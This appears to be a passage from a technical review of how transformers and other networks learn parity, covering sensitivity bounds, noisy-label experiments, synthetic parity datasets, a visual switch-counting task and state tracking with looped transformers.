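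The same theorem applies to reporting the first bit, because flipping that bit changes the answer on every string. Transformers learn this task reliably at moderate lengths, so the theorem does not predict which tasks fail at the lengths people use. Hahn and Rofin had already made this criticism of older bounds. A stronger result holds if layer normalisation includes the small constant that software usually adds. Then any fixed transformer that must answer with a minimum confidence fails on long enough strings for every function that isn't constant, including majority. Parity may still be special at practical lengths, where the transformers that Kövér and colleagues trained learned majority but not parity.

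### Noise and distractors

Success on parity can also mislead. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on strings in which noise had flipped some bits, with labels taken from the clean strings, and then tested them on clean strings. Transformers learned the parity of 4 bits out of 20 this way more often than LSTMs, although many runs of both failed.

Peters and colleagues call performance on sparse parity "somewhat deceptive" here, because parity is one of the few functions that noise does not distort. Suppose noise flips each bit with probability 0.2 and the target is 1 only if four particular bits are all 1. When those four noisy bits are 1111, the clean bits were 1111 only 41% of the time, so the best prediction from noisy data is always 0. A network trained perfectly on the noisy data would be wrong on a clean 1111. If the target is instead the parity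 of the same four bits, noise leaves it unchanged 56% of the time, because an even number of flips preserves parity. The best prediction is therefore still the parity of the noisy bits.

In tests on 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits, transformers usually got close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but still failed to learn the target. They learned the best predictor for the noisy data instead, which was typically less sensitive than the target. The effect needs fairly high noise rates, which natural data may not have.

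Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, built whole datasets out of parities. Each feature is the parity of half of its d bits, and the network has to find which half. The value of d determines how hard a feature is, and the share of examples on which the feature agrees with the label determines how reliable it is. Paren compared a three-layer feed-forward network (multilayer perceptron) with a three-block transformer in more than 50,000 training runs.

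With 8,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, both networks reliably learned a noiseless feature with d = 16. With ten times as many examples, the perceptron reached d = 22, while the transformer got worse. These are the transformer's accuracies for d = 18:

| Training examples | Training / unseen accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training / unseen accuracy, steps in proportion to examples |
|---|---|---|
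| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer did not even fit its training data, but with ten times as many steps it got a perfect score. So the failure reflects the length of training more than the architecture. Both columns in the second row use 10,000 steps, so the gap between them shows how much the averages vary between sets of runs.

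When Paren made the features less reliable, the transformer performed better with the noise and the perceptron with large features. The perceptron often memorised the wrong labels. These results are consistent with the low-sensitivity bias, but the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture.

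One of the datasets resembles real data more closely than a single parity does. It combines five easy features, each of which predicts the label correctly 60% of the time, with one harder feature that is always right. If the easy features err independently, a majority vote among them is right 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but mostly failed to use the reliable feature once it had ten or more bits. Training on fresh examples at every step helped the perceptron, but the transformer often did worse. A single parity can't be used to test for this failure, because it has no easier feature that partly predicts the label.

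### Parity in pictures

A bit string is already split into symbols and ordered. The main task in *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* doesn't provide this structure. The model sees an image of scattered switches and must determine whether an odd number of them are pressed. Training images have 2 to 10 switches, and test images have up to 20.

The recurrent model sees a small sharp patch of the image and a blurred view of the area around it, then decides where to look next. It trains on example paths and learns to report each switch as it passes. It stayed accurate on images with more switches than it had trained on. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, trained on the whole image with a written list of switch positions. Its accuracy was high up to 10 switches and declined sharply beyond that. The recurrent model also failed to generalise when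 the researchers gave it the whole sharp image, so recurrence alone was not enough.

The researchers then tried a practical task, reading off where a curve crosses the horizontal axis in a figure with several plots. Both models here are versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and one also receives sharp close-ups of the places it chooses to inspect:

| Test images | Whole image only | Whole image and close-ups |
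|---|---|---|
| Same range as training | 57% | 82% |
| More plots | 50% | 77% |
| More crossings | 33% | 67% |
| More of both | 36% | 57% |

Close-ups helped on both tasks. The parity result about recurrence was not tested here, because neither model is recurrent. The close-up model lost accuracy on larger problems as well. The fine-tuned Qwen model clearly beat the recurrent one at finding a target object among distractors in cluttered images, the opposite of what the parity results would predict.

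### Order and memory

A network can solve full parity by counting the 1s, but the visual study includes a variant where that count isn't enough. The model keeps a number modulo 3, starting at 0. Each unpressed switch (0) adds 1 at first, and each pressed switch (1) changes whether later unpressed switches add or subtract 1. The sequences 010 and 001 both contain a single 1, but the first gives 0 and the second gives 2. The model has to remember which of six states it is in (three numbers in two directions), while parity needs only two states.

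Tracking swaps of five objects takes more memory than parity because there are 120 possible arrangements. Jung and colleagues trained looped transformers on at most 10 swaps and tested them on 20 to 40. Enlarging the block that the model repeats raised accuracy from 4.6% to 35.1%, while a much larger ordinary transformer stayed at 0%. The looped model was still near chance on more than 40 swaps.

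A network that cannot compute parity from a list of swaps cannot track the swapped objects either, because their final arrangement determines whether the number of swaps was odd or even. Computing parity is not enough to track them, though, as the A5 experiments showed.

How the input is written also matters. Jung and colleagues' looped model generalised to longer lists only when each swap was a single token. When they spelled out each swap in several tokens, like a short sentence, the model needed position signals to learn even the short problems. With absolute position signals, it solved all the short problems but only 0.3% of those with 11 to 19 swaps. Parity with one bit per token doesn't require a model to work out what each operation is, which a model reading ordinary text has to do all the time.
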